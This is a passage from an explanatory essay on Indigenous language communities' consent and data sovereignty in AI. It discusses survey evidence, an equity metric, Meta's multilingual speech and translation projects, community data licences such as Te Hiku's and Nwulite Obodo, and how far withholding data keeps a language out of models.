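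They also wanted a part in making it. Participants thought it important that researchers include people from the community, partly because only members know how the language is used. They were split 12 to 10 in favour of releasing an experimental system before it worked well. On who should own the data, 29% of the answers named the community, 21% the speakers who took part and 17% the outside researchers. (These seem to be shares of answers and not of people, since the percentages do not fit a group of 22.)

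Their worries resemble the reasons other communities give for refusing. Some feared that a system would reveal ceremonial secrets, or that developers would standardise a language with many variants. Some communities also rely on outsiders not understanding their language when they discuss strategy at assemblies, and a good translation system would remove that privacy.

The sample is small and probably tilted towards people who like technology. Mager and colleagues recruited volunteers through project websites, social media and their own contacts. Someone who thinks outsiders should not study the language is unlikely to fill in a researcher's form about it. The researchers do not claim to represent whole communities, or Indigenous peoples outside the Americas. The survey is still decent evidence against assuming that Indigenous speakers generally want to be left out.

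Meta's interviews before building its 2022 translation system support the same conclusion and have similar problems. Costa-jussà and colleagues spoke by video to 44 native speakers of 36 languages. Most were immigrants in the United States and Europe, and 17 worked in technology. Most of the speakers were glad when existing services included their language, and a few said it made them feel seen. Their main complaint was the poor quality of these services. Such people may be unusually alert to the risks of technology, as Costa-jussà and colleagues suggest, but they are also unusually likely to have a good phone, a fast connection and a second language.

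### A measure of how well technology meets demand

Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, turned the equity argument into a number. They first give each language a utility, u:

u = performance in the language / best attainable performance

Where nobody knows the best attainable performance, they use the best score that any language has reached. Each language then gets a share of total demand, d, which depends on its number of speakers, n:

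d = n^τ / (the sum of n^τ over all languages)

The exponent τ (tau) sets how much the number of speakers matters. At τ = 1, demand is proportional to speakers, so every person counts equally. At τ = 0, every language counts equally, however few people speak it. The overall score, M, adds up demand times utility:

M = Σ d · u

M runs from 0, where nobody benefits, to 1, where every language has the best technology attainable.

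Suppose the world has three languages, with 1,000 million, 50 million and 0.2 million speakers. A system scores 0.95 on the largest and 0.70 on the middle one. The smallest language's community has refused, so the system scores 0 on it. At τ = 1:

M = (1,000 × 0.95 + 50 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0) / 1,050.2 = 0.94

At τ = 0, each language has a third of the demand:

M = (0.95 + 0.70 + 0) / 3 = 0.55

Now suppose the developer ignores the refusal, scrapes what it can find, and gets the smallest language up to 0.6. Alternatively, it could respect the refusal and take that language out of the sum. The table shows the result of each choice:

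| The refused language | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Rises to 0.6 without consent | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Leaves the sum | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

At τ = 0, overriding the refusal raises the score from 0.55 to 0.75. This setting gives small languages the most weight, so it also gives a developer the most reason to ignore their refusals. At τ = 1, a developer gains almost nothing by serving those 200,000 people, whether they refused a model or asked for one. The formula has no term for consent, so a model the community built itself counts the same as one built over its objections.

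Taking refused languages out of the sum fixes this, but a developer that decides for itself which languages count as refused can then improve its score by dropping the ones it handles badly. In the example, dropping the middle language as well would raise M to 0.95. Anyone who removes languages from the sum should list them and say who refused on behalf of each one.

"Demand" is also a slightly misleading name, since the formula counts speakers, not people who want the technology. Blasi and colleagues offer it as a guide to allocating resources and say it does not replace studying each group's needs closely. They find that a low τ would put languages such as Northern Sámi and Warlpiri, an Aboriginal Australian language, near the top of the list of priorities. In *Towards a More Inclusive AI*, Paul, Buckchash and colleagues (2024) have since trained models of Northern Sámi, which has about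 25,000 speakers, on publicly available text. They give inclusion as their reason, although some Sámi people oppose outside research on their languages.

The most useful finding for the equity argument comes from Blasi and colleagues, who found that the approximate economic output of a language's speakers predicts the number of research papers on it better than the number of speakers does. This suggests that technologists neglect most languages because the speakers are poor, and hardly ever because a community has refused. A company that cites respect for sovereignty as its reason for ignoring thousands of languages would need to show that their speakers had asked it to.

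### Programmes that aim at every language

Meta has run the best-documented programmes to extend language coverage. In 2022, No Language Left Behind covered 202 languages, including Māori, roughly twice as many as translation systems usually did. The team said it wanted to put underserved communities first and redistribute power and resources to them. It gave the models away and built a version to help Wikipedia editors translate articles into 25 languages. For training data, it relied heavily on web text that software had found and matched with translations, and it also used smaller sets of translations produced by professionals.

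Omnilingual ASR followed in November 2025 and transcribes more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no speech recogniser had covered before. Users can also add a language by giving the system a few recordings with transcripts, though it transcribes added languages less accurately. Keren and colleagues present this as a way for speakers to take the initiative, but an outsider with a few recordings could add a language just as easily without permission.

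The project paid many of the people it recorded, through local organisations that recruited them. It aimed to record ten native speakers per language, for an hour each, in 350 to 400 languages. Speakers chose from over 1,500 questions, such as whether it is better to have a few close friends or many casual acquaintances, and could skip any they disliked. Meta also funded community projects, including a Mozilla fund that brought more than 170 new language communities into Common Voice, a public collection of volunteer recordings.

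These arrangements are clearly better than scraping, but they cover only a small part of the data. The commissioned recordings would total at most 4,000 hours if every speaker delivered, less than 0.1% of the 4.3 million hours of untranscribed speech the team first trained the model on, which included a large internal collection. But they mattered far more than their size suggests. For languages new to the system, the newly collected recordings, including the Mozilla ones, cut the average character error rate (word error rate, but counted in letters) from 47% to 23%.

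Payment also went to individuals, not communities. Keren and colleagues' main stated criteria for including a language are that people speak it, that it has an established writing system and that other projects have not already covered it. The criteria do not include whether the community objects. The Keiwa of San Ramón, which its speakers decided to stop writing, would probably be excluded, but only because transcripts need an alphabet. Keren and colleagues do acknowledge that some people may feel financial pressure to contribute, and that others could use the technology for surveillance.

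In March 2026 Meta extended the approach to translation. In *Omnilingual MT*, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) describe a system that translates from 1,600 languages and into about 1,200. They argue that existing systems do not cover most of the world's 7,000 languages, and that models can often understand a small language but not write it. For many languages the main source of translated text was the Bible, which exists in more languages than almost any other text. The team also used web pages and commissioned new translations in some of the languages with the least data.

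Using the Bible conflicts with the views of several speakers surveyed by Mager and colleagues, who named religion as a subject that machine translation should avoid. Missionaries used translation to change Indigenous cultures, and one of the researchers comes from a community in Mexico where a translated Bible set off an internal conflict. Mager and colleagues recommend against using the Bible in massively multilingual projects that have no close relationship with each community. Alastruey and colleagues, by contrast, describe its drawbacks as narrow subject matter and old-fashioned style.

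The headline counts also need careful reading. Omnilingual ASR gets no more than one character in ten wrong in 78% of the 1,570 languages tested, but in only 36% of those with under ten hours of training data. By its makers' standard, the translation system understands just over 400 languages "sufficiently well", about twice as many as before. "Every language" also excludes the roughly 150 signed languages, which a speech recogniser cannot process. The equity argument applies equally to users of New Zealand Sign Language, but they gain nothing from a programme that counts only spoken languages.

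### Do these programmes serve speakers or their builders?

In 2024 the linguist Steven Bird published a paper asking whether language technology has to be extractive. Keren and colleagues cite it in warning that outside institutions may take language data and return little of value to the speakers. Te Hiku objects more specifically that multilingual test sets suit developers and not the speakers of any one language. If both are right, a programme can report steady progress while producing nothing that a particular community wants.

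There is good evidence for the complaint. Omnilingual ASR trained and tested its models on FLEURS, a dataset whose Māori data Te Hiku found very poor. Developers can report a system's average error rate across 102 languages without knowing whether it is any use to Māori speakers. A count of languages covered is rather like Blasi and colleagues' measure at τ = 0, because each new language adds one to the total, whether or not its speakers wanted it included.

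The charge that researchers do this work for prestige is weaker. Keren and colleagues say that other researchers often see work on small languages as less publishable because it rarely improves scores on the standard tests. Blasi and colleagues found that papers covering more languages did not attract more citations. A researcher who cared only about reputation would do better to stick to English. Meta's teams may well be sincere, but they may still build what is easiest to measure.

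Defenders of coverage also question who gets to speak for a language. They argue that the elders, broadcasters or councils who refuse have often not consulted the learner in a distant city, the patient at a clinic or the person who needs a synthetic voice. Some of these people need the technology more than anyone who made the decision. Leaders who refuse without considering them are doing what they criticize companies for, which is making decisions about a language without consulting the people affected.

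This is a serious point, but Meta did not consult most of those people either. Forty-four interviews cannot represent the views of people who speak 202 languages, and paying ten people to record themselves is not the same as asking a community whether it wants a model. If nobody has asked these speakers, a company should ask them rather than assume that they would say yes. Even if they did say yes, that would not entitle any outside company to build the model, since some would prefer one that their own community runs.

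Hakaraia-Tino's case supports coverage, but not Meta's way of providing it. Te Hiku, which refuses to sell its recordings, agreed to help develop her voice. She needed somebody to build a Māori voice, and that builder did not have to cover a thousand other languages. But she had to wait until one small station had the time and funding, and in a community that refused every model she would have had nobody to ask. A community considering such a refusal should first hear from people in her position, and should be able to tell them what they will have instead.

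## Sharing data on the community's terms

People who hold the third position think communities have more than two options. A community that dislikes scraping but wants useful tools can let some people use its recordings and turn others away, charge those who can pay, or build a model itself and keep it. RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025) quotes Kirikowhai Mikaere, lead technician at a body that works for iwi leaders, as saying Māori data sovereignty is "really not about restriction". Te Hiku similarly writes in *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* that data "cannot be kept as a relic in a museum".

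Sharing data on the community's terms might give speakers most of the useful tools they could miss by withholding it, while preserving most of the control they would lose to scraping. But this works only if the terms still hold once somebody else has the data, which depends largely on who would enforce them and how.

### Te Hiku's guardianship licence

Te Hiku Media keeps several versions of its Kaitiakitanga licence on GitHub, and they assign guardianship differently. Under the *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, Te Hiku remains the guardian of its transcription tool, but whoever uploads a recording remains the guardian of that recording. A tribal archive can therefore transcribe its tapes without giving up guardianship of them. Rongo, the pronunciation app, keeps a learner's recordings on the phone unless the learner decides to share them. If they do, Te Hiku Media becomes the guardian of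 the shared recordings and the model's scores for them, and may use both to improve its models.

The licence for the online speech service bars surveillance, data mining and anything inconsistent with the principles of Māori data sovereignty, as Kukutai notes. The transcription tool's licence forbids anyone to use the tool to build Māori datasets or language models. Otherwise, a company could run a thousand hours of Māori radio through the tool and get a training set without using Te Hiku's archive.

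Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* lets the station grant access to people whose intentions fit Māori customs and values. The station can therefore refuse an applicant who would obey every written rule and still do something objectionable. But developers can't tell in advance whether the station will accept them, and it reserves the right to change the licence. The station's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) explains that its team is too small to answer every request and that it puts Indigenous communities first. An honest developer from outside those communities may therefore never get a reply.

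Te Hiku's best way to enforce its agreement is probably to control access to its speech model. Outside developers send audio to the service and receive text, so they never get a copy of the model, and Te Hiku presumably doesn't need to go to court to cut off anyone who breaks the agreement. Rongo is an exception because it runs the speech software on the phone, where a determined engineer might be able to copy it.

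Nobody may adopt the licence without Te Hiku's approval. A New Zealand government lab has that approval and uses the licence by default for cultural content, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*. The lab embeds the licence wording in each image, report or video so that the conditions stay with the file when people share it.

### Two African licences

Te Hiku decides case by case who may use its tools. The Nwulite Obodo licence, which Chijioke Okorie and Melissa Omino designed for African language data, sorts users by country instead. The reason, according to Tarkowski (2026) in *noodl*, is that an ordinary open licence gives a researcher in Nairobi and a multinational company the same permission, but only the company has the computers and staff to make much use of it. The company can then get a product to African users before any local developer, and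 may take the whole market. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, commissioned this analysis and supported the licence's development, so the analysis is not independent.

Users in countries that the World Bank does not class as high-income get familiar open terms, which require them to credit the source and share anything they make from the data on the same conditions. Users in high-income countries must also provide a benefit that the data's owners specify, such as money, computing time, training or a part in the research, before they use the data. The licence does not ban commercial use, so a company that provides the benefit may sell what it builds.

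Lelapa AI, an African research lab, objected during the consultation that there are also large differences in power among poorer countries. It went on to develop its own licence, Esethu, which distinguishes between use in Africa and use anywhere else. *The Esethu Framework* (2025) presents the licence along with its first dataset, recordings of native speakers reading aloud in isiXhosa, a South African language. The choice of dividing line makes a large difference to some developers:

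| Developer's location | Ordinary open licence | Nwulite Obodo | Esethu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Same terms as everyone | Open terms | African terms |
| India | Same terms as everyone | Open terms | Non-African terms |
| China | Same terms as everyone | Open terms | Non-African terms |
| United States | Same terms as everyone | Must provide a benefit | Non-African terms |

China's row is the most awkward for Nwulite Obodo. Tarkowski points out that the licence is meant to correct imbalances of power, yet Chinese AI companies, which include some of the largest in the world, owe nothing under it. A multinational might also try to obtain the data through an office in a poorer country, since the obligation depends on where the recipient is located.

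The makers of a speech dataset in Dholuo, a Kenyan language with about five million speakers, were the first to use the licence. They worked out the sharing rules in workshops and chose the licence there. Okorie found in similar workshops that many people in African language technology were using open licences without fully understanding them. Some funders also require the data they pay for to carry no conditions, which leaves its creators nothing to negotiate with.

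At least two Cameroonian datasets also use the Nwulite Obodo licence, which Tarkowski describes as having a single dataset. Both add extra restrictions. Mozilla Data Collective's *Ewondo-French Parallel Corpus* (2025) forbids use in generative AI, and its *Bulu-TTS-Dataset 1.0* (2026) permits only research and forbids users to share the data again. The ban on resharing seems to conflict with a licence designed to let people pass data on under the same terms, so users and courts might reasonably be unsure which rule applies.

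Some advocates of openness object that such licences enclose a commons by restricting what everyone could previously share. Tarkowski replies that Nwulite Obodo is still a standard public licence that most of the world can use freely. That seems true of the licence itself, but less so of the Bulu dataset. Omino replies that the communities do want to share, and that openness as it now works "is actually harming them".

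Tarkowski treats enforcement as an open question. Somebody has to notice that a company used the data without providing the benefit, and then act. The licence's designers hope to prevent some breaches by educating users, which may work with a university but is unlikely to deter a company that intends to break the terms.

### A platform that checks who is downloading

Mozilla Data Collective tries to solve part of this problem by authenticating the people who access its datasets and binding them by contract. Data owners choose a licence or write their own, and can govern their data as individuals, a co-operative or a trust. Since 2026 they have also been able to approve or reject individual requests for access.

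Data owners may set a price and keep all of it, while the buyer pays Mozilla an extra 5%, according to Axios' *Mozilla establishes AI data-sharing collective* (2025). SiliconANGLE (2026) still described the payment system as forthcoming in June 2026, so it's too early to say whether developers will pay.

Communities can reserve commercial rights more simply. Mozilla Data Collective's *Everyday Interactions in Ibọnọ and Obolo Languages*, a Nigerian dataset, is free for education, research and personal use. Anyone who wants to sell a product built on it must ask its makers for separate permission. This addresses the common objection to commercial use without requiring the makers to vet every student.

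The platform records who took a copy, which helps if a dataset turns up somewhere it shouldn't, but it can't take the copy back. The Ewondo corpus is only about 138 kilobytes, small enough to email. The platform's contract may also suit communities poorly. Mozilla Data Collective's *Terms of Service* (2025) require data suppliers to settle disputes by individual arbitration and give up class actions, although a language community's claim is usually collective.

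### Labels for material that someone else owns

A licence is useful only to someone who holds the rights to the material. Local Contexts' *TK Licenses* explains that the organisation began work in 2008 on licences for traditional knowledge, modelled on the standard open ones. A more urgent problem for the communities it worked with was that museums, archives and researchers often held the copyright in their recordings, which left the communities with nothing to license. Traditional Knowledge labels are a response to that problem.

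The labels on the Passamaquoddy recordings in the Library of Congress are an example. A related set of ten labels covers research data on plants, animals and other genetic resources. One records that a community has conditions for consent. Another records that the community is open to commercial use, which illustrates the third position because a community can use the label to invite companies to use its data. Kukutai reports that three iwi have put such labels on a nationally important biodiversity database.

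The labels have no legal force of their own, but an archive could give them some by requiring users to agree to respect them before getting access. The community would then benefit from a contract between the archive and its users. For recordings that a library already owns, this may be the most a community can get without a change in the law.

### A voice for one dialect

A community can also keep its data and build the model itself. Te Taka Keegan and Kingsley Eng did this with their synthetic voice for the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect of Māori. Ngaringi Katipa, a translator and teacher of the language, first read passages from books, which gave them four and a half hours of audio. She then read sentences and words, some of them very rare, from a list compiled by Keegan's brother Peter, a Māori linguist. After cleaning the recordings, they had seven hours and 45 minutes of audio.

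Eng tested the software with letters as written and with letters first converted into a description of their sounds. The second method worked far better because the software did not have to learn Māori pronunciation from scratch. Eng also tested three freely available systems and chose one that can run on a local machine without an internet connection, which suits people who want to control the model themselves.

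The finished voice had a word error rate of 6.78%. Testers usually measure this for a synthetic voice by transcribing what it says and comparing the transcript with the text it was meant to read. Keegan and Eng also played human and synthetic clips to 68 fluent speakers, who told them apart 65% of the time. Guessing would give about 50% if half the clips were synthetic. Listeners who could tell in 30% of cases and guessed in the rest would be expected to score 65% (30 + 70/2). The result is rather impressive because some of the listeners were Katipa's relatives. We can learn little from it about conversation, though, because the voice only reads out text that someone else has written.

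Keegan has not released the voice publicly. Under ordinary intellectual property law it belongs to Katipa, but he says that from a Māori perspective it belongs to the collective, as a treasure passed down to her through her ancestors. He is discussing guardianship of the voice with Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa, the three iwi she belongs to. The iwi would presumably need an agreement with her to gain legal authority, and it should cover what happens if her heirs and the iwi later disagree.

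The money came from Google. University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* (2025) reports that an unsolicited email to Keegan led to a substantial gift with no restrictions, which let him employ Eng and pay Katipa and other language experts. Google claimed no share of the result. Keegan still thinks Māori should build their own tools, because the world has some 8,000 languages and the people who speak a language care about it most.

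Other iwi can copy the method, and Keegan has offered to help them, but they can't count on a similar email. A company donated hosting and computing power, but only for a year. Keegan eventually wants a large language model for each iwi that wants one. Making one would be much harder than making a voice, because a chatbot has to learn what to say as well as how to pronounce it, and few dialects have much written text.

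### Models that stay with the researchers

IBM and the University of São Paulo have tried a different arrangement in Brazil. *Harnessing the Power of Artificial Intelligence to Vitalize Endangered Indigenous Languages* (Pinhanez, Cavalin et al., 2024) describes their work with speakers of Guarani Mbya, a language spoken by about 6,000 people. In 2023, the Tenondé Porã community, on the edge of São Paulo, invited the researchers to try out writing tools with students at its high school.

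The team chose writing tools for teenagers partly because people often lose interest in an Indigenous language at about that age, and forget it more easily if they can't read and write it. In weekly two-hour workshops, the students used prototypes and discussed how to improve them. The resulting writing assistant had simple dictionaries, word prediction and basic translation. The researchers made the translator by further training a good German-English one on material from dictionaries, schoolbooks and folk tales.

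The team follows four rules, which it calls damage containment. Everyone who handles the data learns about the dangers of releasing it without permission. The team does not publish the data or the models, or even share them with other AI researchers. It tests and deploys tools only with the community's express authorisation, since a model trained on so little text may produce something offensive. It also tells the community what data and models exist and what is wrong with them.

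This arrangement gives the community a veto over each use, which is more than most licences offer. But the researchers appear to hold the files, so the veto depends on IBM and the university honouring it even after the people who promised it have left. The arrangement also prevents outsiders from checking the results. A written agreement to transfer or delete the models when the project ends would give the community firmer control.

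Āhau, a Māori technology company, reduces the need for such promises by keeping no copy of the data, which leaves it nothing to sell or leak. Its software lets families store genealogies and cultural knowledge, and Kukutai explains that it encrypts everything on the family's own devices or on a computer belonging to their kinship group. A speech archive could use the same design, but the community would then have to maintain the computers and train any models itself.

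### Google's voice and UNESCO's data commons

Large companies have made some concessions to these ideas. Google's *Maps has an authentic new voice in New Zealand* announces a navigation voice that speaks English with a New Zealand accent and pronounces Māori place names correctly. Google had been unable to deliver something similar for the Say it Tika campaign in 2017. For the new voice, it worked with the Māori Language Commission, which will initially be guardian of the Māori word list. The plan is to hand that role to a wider group of custodians so that Māori researchers and communities can use the data.

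The agreement is narrow. Google announced no similar role for the Commission over the voice model or the product. The place names came from public data, so anyone could assemble a similar list, though not necessarily the pronunciations. The Commission is also a government body, not an iwi (tribe), which matters to people who think each iwi should be guardian of its own names. Still, drivers get better pronunciation, and Google has accepted that someone else should look after part of what it built. A company could make the same arrangement for recordings or test sets.

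UNESCO has backed a more ambitious version called "data commons". According to AIthropology Lab, these are the focus of the conclusions that UNESCO published on 21 October 2026, after its New York meeting with Microsoft and The GovLab. The GovLab's *New Commons Incubator Launches to Support Indigenous-Led Language and Cultural Data Commons* defines them as shared arrangements in which a community collectively decides how to manage its data and who may use it, and the benefits return to the community. *Navigating Indigenous Data Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, by Verhulst, Harris and colleagues, calls them a "middle path" between exclusion from technology and the extraction of knowledge without consent.

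So far the practical support is modest. The three organisations are running a six-month programme for five or six Indigenous-led teams. A panel of Indigenous experts judges the teams' proposals. A broader competition in 2025 drew more than 175 entries, many about Indigenous languages, so interest far exceeds the places available. The programme offers mentoring and helps teams write proposals for funders, but it does not itself set up any commons. AIthropology Lab points out that the conclusions are not binding, and that communities still have less money and bargaining power than the companies they would deal with.

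### Honest users and scrapers

Licence conditions may burden volunteers who respect them more than companies that ignore them. Suppose a volunteer wants to add a community's word list to a free spell-checker, but the licence allows only users whose intentions fit the community's customs. The volunteer can't vouch for every stranger who downloads the program, and will probably leave the language out. A company that scrapes the same words from the web won't read the licence. Trosterud and two colleagues found that some Sámi people would rather publish every text for anyone to build on.

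The projects that restrict their own data have also relied on free software from others. Te Hiku built its first recogniser on free software from Mozilla, and Eng's voice uses free software throughout. Defenders of these restrictions can answer that programmers who give away code are sharing their own work, whereas a station's archive contains other people's voices. This is a fair reason to treat recordings differently from code, but a weaker reason to restrict a spelling list. A community that wants volunteers to support its language would do well to license its recordings and spelling lists separately.

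A licence tells universities, public broadcasters and careful companies how they may use a community's data. Without one, they would have to choose between taking the data and leaving it alone. A licence won't stop scrapers who ignore licences. The terms matter more when the community has material that isn't on the web, such as transcribed interviews with elders.

### Can a small community enforce its terms?

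A company that cares only about money will buy a licence if breaking the terms would cost it more. Let F be the licence fee, p the chance that the community discovers a breach and wins, and D what the company would then have to pay. The licence deters the company if

p × D > F

Suppose the fee is $20,000. If p is only 2%, because the community has no lawyer and can't see what went into the model, D has to exceed $1 million. If a platform's download records and some legal help raise p to 20%, D only has to exceed $100,000. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a community may gain more from a better chance of catching a breach than from a stricter licence. Small communities should probably share a platform or a legal fund, because few could afford either alone.

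Companies have other reasons to comply, such as their reputation and their hopes of future access. These reasons probably matter most to firms that want a lasting relationship with the community, as Google seems to in New Zealand, and they don't influence a developer whose name nobody knows.

### What a shared model gives away

A community that shares a model but keeps the recordings can still expose private stories, because language models can repeat passages from their training text when prompted in certain ways. The safest precaution is to leave such material out of training, since a filter added afterwards may miss some of it.

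A more general problem is that anyone with free access to the voice could copy it. Keegan and Eng needed under eight hours of speech to make it, so someone could record it reading aloud for that long and use the audio to make an imitation, without asking Katipa or the iwi. If the service limited each user to ten minutes of speech a day, collecting seven hours and 45 minutes would take about 47 days, and the guardians would have some chance of noticing. But someone with fifty accounts could do it in a day, and the limit would also frustrate a blind person who wanted to listen to a novel.

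Te Hiku bans people from using its transcription tool to build models, which addresses this kind of copying, but only among those who have accepted the licence. The guardians have to weigh convenience against protection, and a community that wants its language heard everywhere may reasonably accept some copying.

### Refusals that terms cannot satisfy

This approach suits people who object to commercial use, or who want payment, credit or a say in how a tool sounds. It could also suit the palawa kani programme, which wants Aboriginal people to become competent in the language first. A licence could give community members access now and others access later.

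A licence does much less for the Sinti who fear surveillance. Te Hiku's licence bars surveillance, but a police force that wanted to monitor speakers would not sign it. A licence also does not help San Ramón, which stopped writing its language, because it regulates copies of the language and that community decided that some copies should not exist. Nor does it address the concerns of people who object to any outside model of their language.

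New terms can't undo old permissions. The elders who recorded for the Lakota Language Consortium signed unrestricted releases, so the tribe would have to negotiate new releases or win in court. New terms also can't cover audio that companies have already scraped and trained on, unless the companies agree to them.

Some communities would accept this approach but can't run it. Nwulite Obodo needs somebody to decide what benefit to ask for, answer requests and check that users deliver it, and Tarkowski thinks it also needs a trusted institution to manage access. Te Hiku has staff and government funding but still can't answer everyone who writes to it. A community with a dozen elderly speakers and no office would need someone to pay for that work, and might prefer to spend the money on teaching.

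## Does withholding data keep a language out of models?

A licence gives a community bargaining power only if developers need something the community holds. People who defend refusal often assume that developers do. People who want AI to cover every language can reply that refusal seldom keeps a language out of models and mostly makes the resulting models worse. This part of the disagreement is factual, and the answer varies considerably from one language to another.

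If a community refuses to share its data, a developer can still try at least five methods: scraping public material, using religious recordings, relying on what a model has learned from other languages, putting a grammar book in the model's prompt, or generating training text by machine.

### Public text and audio

A language model learns to write from text alone, so a chatbot may write a language well even if a radio station withholds all its recordings. Plenty of Māori text is public. For *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development*, University of Waikato researchers took Māori Wikipedia articles, government documents and university theses from the web. They also had old newspapers, a Māori Bible and a collection of parliamentary debates that Te Hiku itself shares on GitHub. A large company can collect far more. This is probably why Te Hiku's refusal to sell its archive didn't stop chatbots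 from writing Māori, or OpenAI from finding enough Māori audio to include the language in Whisper.

How well withholding data works depends on how much speakers publish. A community that successfully revives its language, with news sites and teenagers who post in it, also makes the language easier to model. It could prevent that only by publishing less, which would hurt the revival.

### Recorded scripture

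Many languages have little on the web except a Bible. By 2019, the Christian organisation Faith Comes By Hearing offered audio Bibles with matching text in 1,294 languages, according to *MaSS* (2019). Only native speakers take part in the recordings.

Meta used such recordings for its Massively Multilingual Speech project (MMS), which Pratap, Tjandra and colleagues (2023) describe in *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages*. The team downloaded readings of the New Testament and trained speech recognition and synthetic voices for 1,107 languages. Meta's *Preserving the World’s Language Diversity Through AI* (2023) reports an average of 32 hours per language, about a tenth of what Te Hiku collected in its competition but enough for a usable model.

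A recorded chapter can last 43 minutes, which is too long to train on, so the team had to work out which words matched which seconds of audio. It started with a speech recogniser trained on 8,000 hours of audio in 127 languages, with all the text converted to Latin letters. The recogniser estimated the likely letters at each moment, and an algorithm found the timing that best fitted the known text. The team then cut the audio into verses of about 12 seconds, trained a better recogniser on the most confident matches, and repeated the matching. Finally, for each language, it trained a model on half the verses, used that model to transcribe the other half, and dropped the verses with poor transcriptions.

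None of these steps needs anyone who speaks the language. When Pratap and colleagues wanted to check whether the models overused religious words, they could not find speakers of most of the languages, so they used word counts instead. (The overuse was slight, under one percentage point on average across 51 languages.)

Recognising which language someone is speaking takes even less data. The project also gathered 7,700 hours of recordings without text in 3,809 languages, about two hours per language, and its language identifier covers 4,017 languages. A group that fears surveillance might worry about this tool as much as about transcription, since it could help someone find the group's conversations among many others.

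### The complaint against Meta

Pine and the First Peoples' Cultural Council accuse Meta of scraping recordings of four Indigenous languages of Canada from Faith Comes By Hearing, in apparent violation of that organization's terms. They also say Meta released synthetic voices in these languages without the knowledge or permission of the people who made the recordings. By their account, Meta's team reported in a later version of its paper that it had consulted no Indigenous communities or speakers before the release.

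In its announcement, three years before this statement, Meta called the recordings "publicly available". That explains how the team got them but does not show that anyone agreed to this use. Pratap and colleagues consulted Christian ethicists, who concluded that most Christians would not consider the New Testament too sacred for machine learning. That conclusion does not address possible objections from the people who recorded the text. Most of the recordings have a single reader, and in a language with a few hundred speakers, neighbours might well recognise the voice.

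Willison points out in *Introducing speech-to-text, text-to-speech, and more for 1,100+ languages* that Meta's licence for the models forbids commercial use. This partly addresses the worry that companies will sell a language back to its speakers, but it does much less to stop a government that wants to listen in on them.

Even if Meta had followed the provider's terms exactly, the readers might still not have known, because permission would have come from the provider, not from them. *OpenBibleTTS* (2026), a newer dataset for synthetic voices in 37 languages, uses scripture that Bible-translation organisations have released under an open licence, so its makers can't be accused of scraping against the publisher's terms. But a community that objects to outside models of its language is no better off, unless it had a say in the licence. Developers could therefore comply fully with publishers'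 terms and still use scripture to model a language against its community's wishes.

### A Sinti New Testament

Sinte Romani, the variety of Romani that Sinti speak, shows how this can happen even when speakers have strong reasons to keep outsiders from learning their language. Global Recordings Network's *Romani, Sinte language* lists a Sinti New Testament from Faith Comes By Hearing. The 2023 project included a synthetic voice for a related variety, Carpathian Romani, and Meta distributes that voice as *mms-tts-rmc-script_latin*. Sinte Romani is among the languages of the project's successor, Omnilingual ASR, which Keren and colleagues describe. The New Testament recording is the most likely source, because Omnilingual ASR builds on the 2023 project's data.

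Perhaps no one intended to override the Sinti who object. Some Sinti presumably wanted scripture in their own language and helped to record it, a religious organisation put it online, and engineers then collected recordings in every language they could find. The people who made the recording were entitled to do so, but they were probably thinking of Sinti listeners, and the objectors never had a chance to refuse the use of their language in a speech recogniser.

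### Help from other languages

Cross-lingual transfer lets developers model a language with little data from it. Languages share many sounds and spelling habits, so a speech recognition model trained on hundreds of them can transcribe another with moderate accuracy. Keren and colleagues tested this on 32 languages left out of training. The better of their standard models got 26% of characters wrong. A version designed to use examples got 14% wrong when given ten recorded sentences with transcripts.

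German was one of the languages left out. In one example, the ordinary model wrote the German phrase "was kommt als nächstes" (what comes next) as "vas comt als nekstes", which is close in sound but misspelled. With the extra example sentences, the model wrote "was komt als nächstes", with one letter missing.

The test probably overstates how well the method works. Half of the 32 were high-resource languages, and a language like German has close relatives among those the model did train on. The model might do worse on a language with no such relatives. If the untranscribed speech from an earlier stage of training included the 32 languages, they also weren't new to the model. Even so, ten sentences is very little data, and a community that can guard thousands of hours of recordings can hardly stop every speaker from recording that much.

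Someone with more than ten sentences can fine-tune the published models. Keren and colleagues did this for 11 languages, using five to ten hours of recordings for each. The character error rate fell below 2% for Puno Quechua, spoken in Peru, but stayed near 30% for Eloyi, spoken in Nigeria, so a few hours of recordings do not guarantee a good model. Training the smallest model took an hour on 32 graphics processors, which a university or small company could manage.

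A volunteer can do it too. In *MMS Paresi TTS (LoRA)*, gustapoll published a synthetic voice for Paresi, an Indigenous language of Brazil that Meta's project doesn't cover. The volunteer started with Meta's Finnish voice, treating it as the closest available although the two languages are unrelated, and trained it further on Paresi data.

Transfer also means that the effect of one community's refusal depends partly on whether speakers of related languages share their data. Even if Sinti had never recorded any scripture, recordings in other varieties of Romani would probably help a model with the Sinti variety.

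### A grammar book in the prompt

A chatbot can also translate using reference material it never trained on, such as a grammar or word list that a user pastes in. Tanzer and colleagues tested this in 2023 with Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia that linguists had only recently documented and that was missing from the models' training data. They gave models a grammar book of about 500 pages, along with other reference material, and compared the models' translations with those of a person who had studied Kalamang but was not fluent in it.

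*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) identifies several weaknesses in that comparison. The test had only 50 sentences in each direction, most of them short and easy, and the person may have learned some Kalamang from the test itself. In a later evaluation, Google asked the same kind of non-fluent learner to rate both the model's translations and the learner's own.

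Aycock and colleagues also tested which part of the book was useful. They separated its translated example sentences from its explanations of the grammar and gave each to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024. They scored each translation by how many letter sequences and words it shared with a reference translation, with 100 for a perfect match.

| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
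|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Word list | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Explanations without the examples | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples without the explanations | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 more translated sentences | 43.7 | 46.1 |

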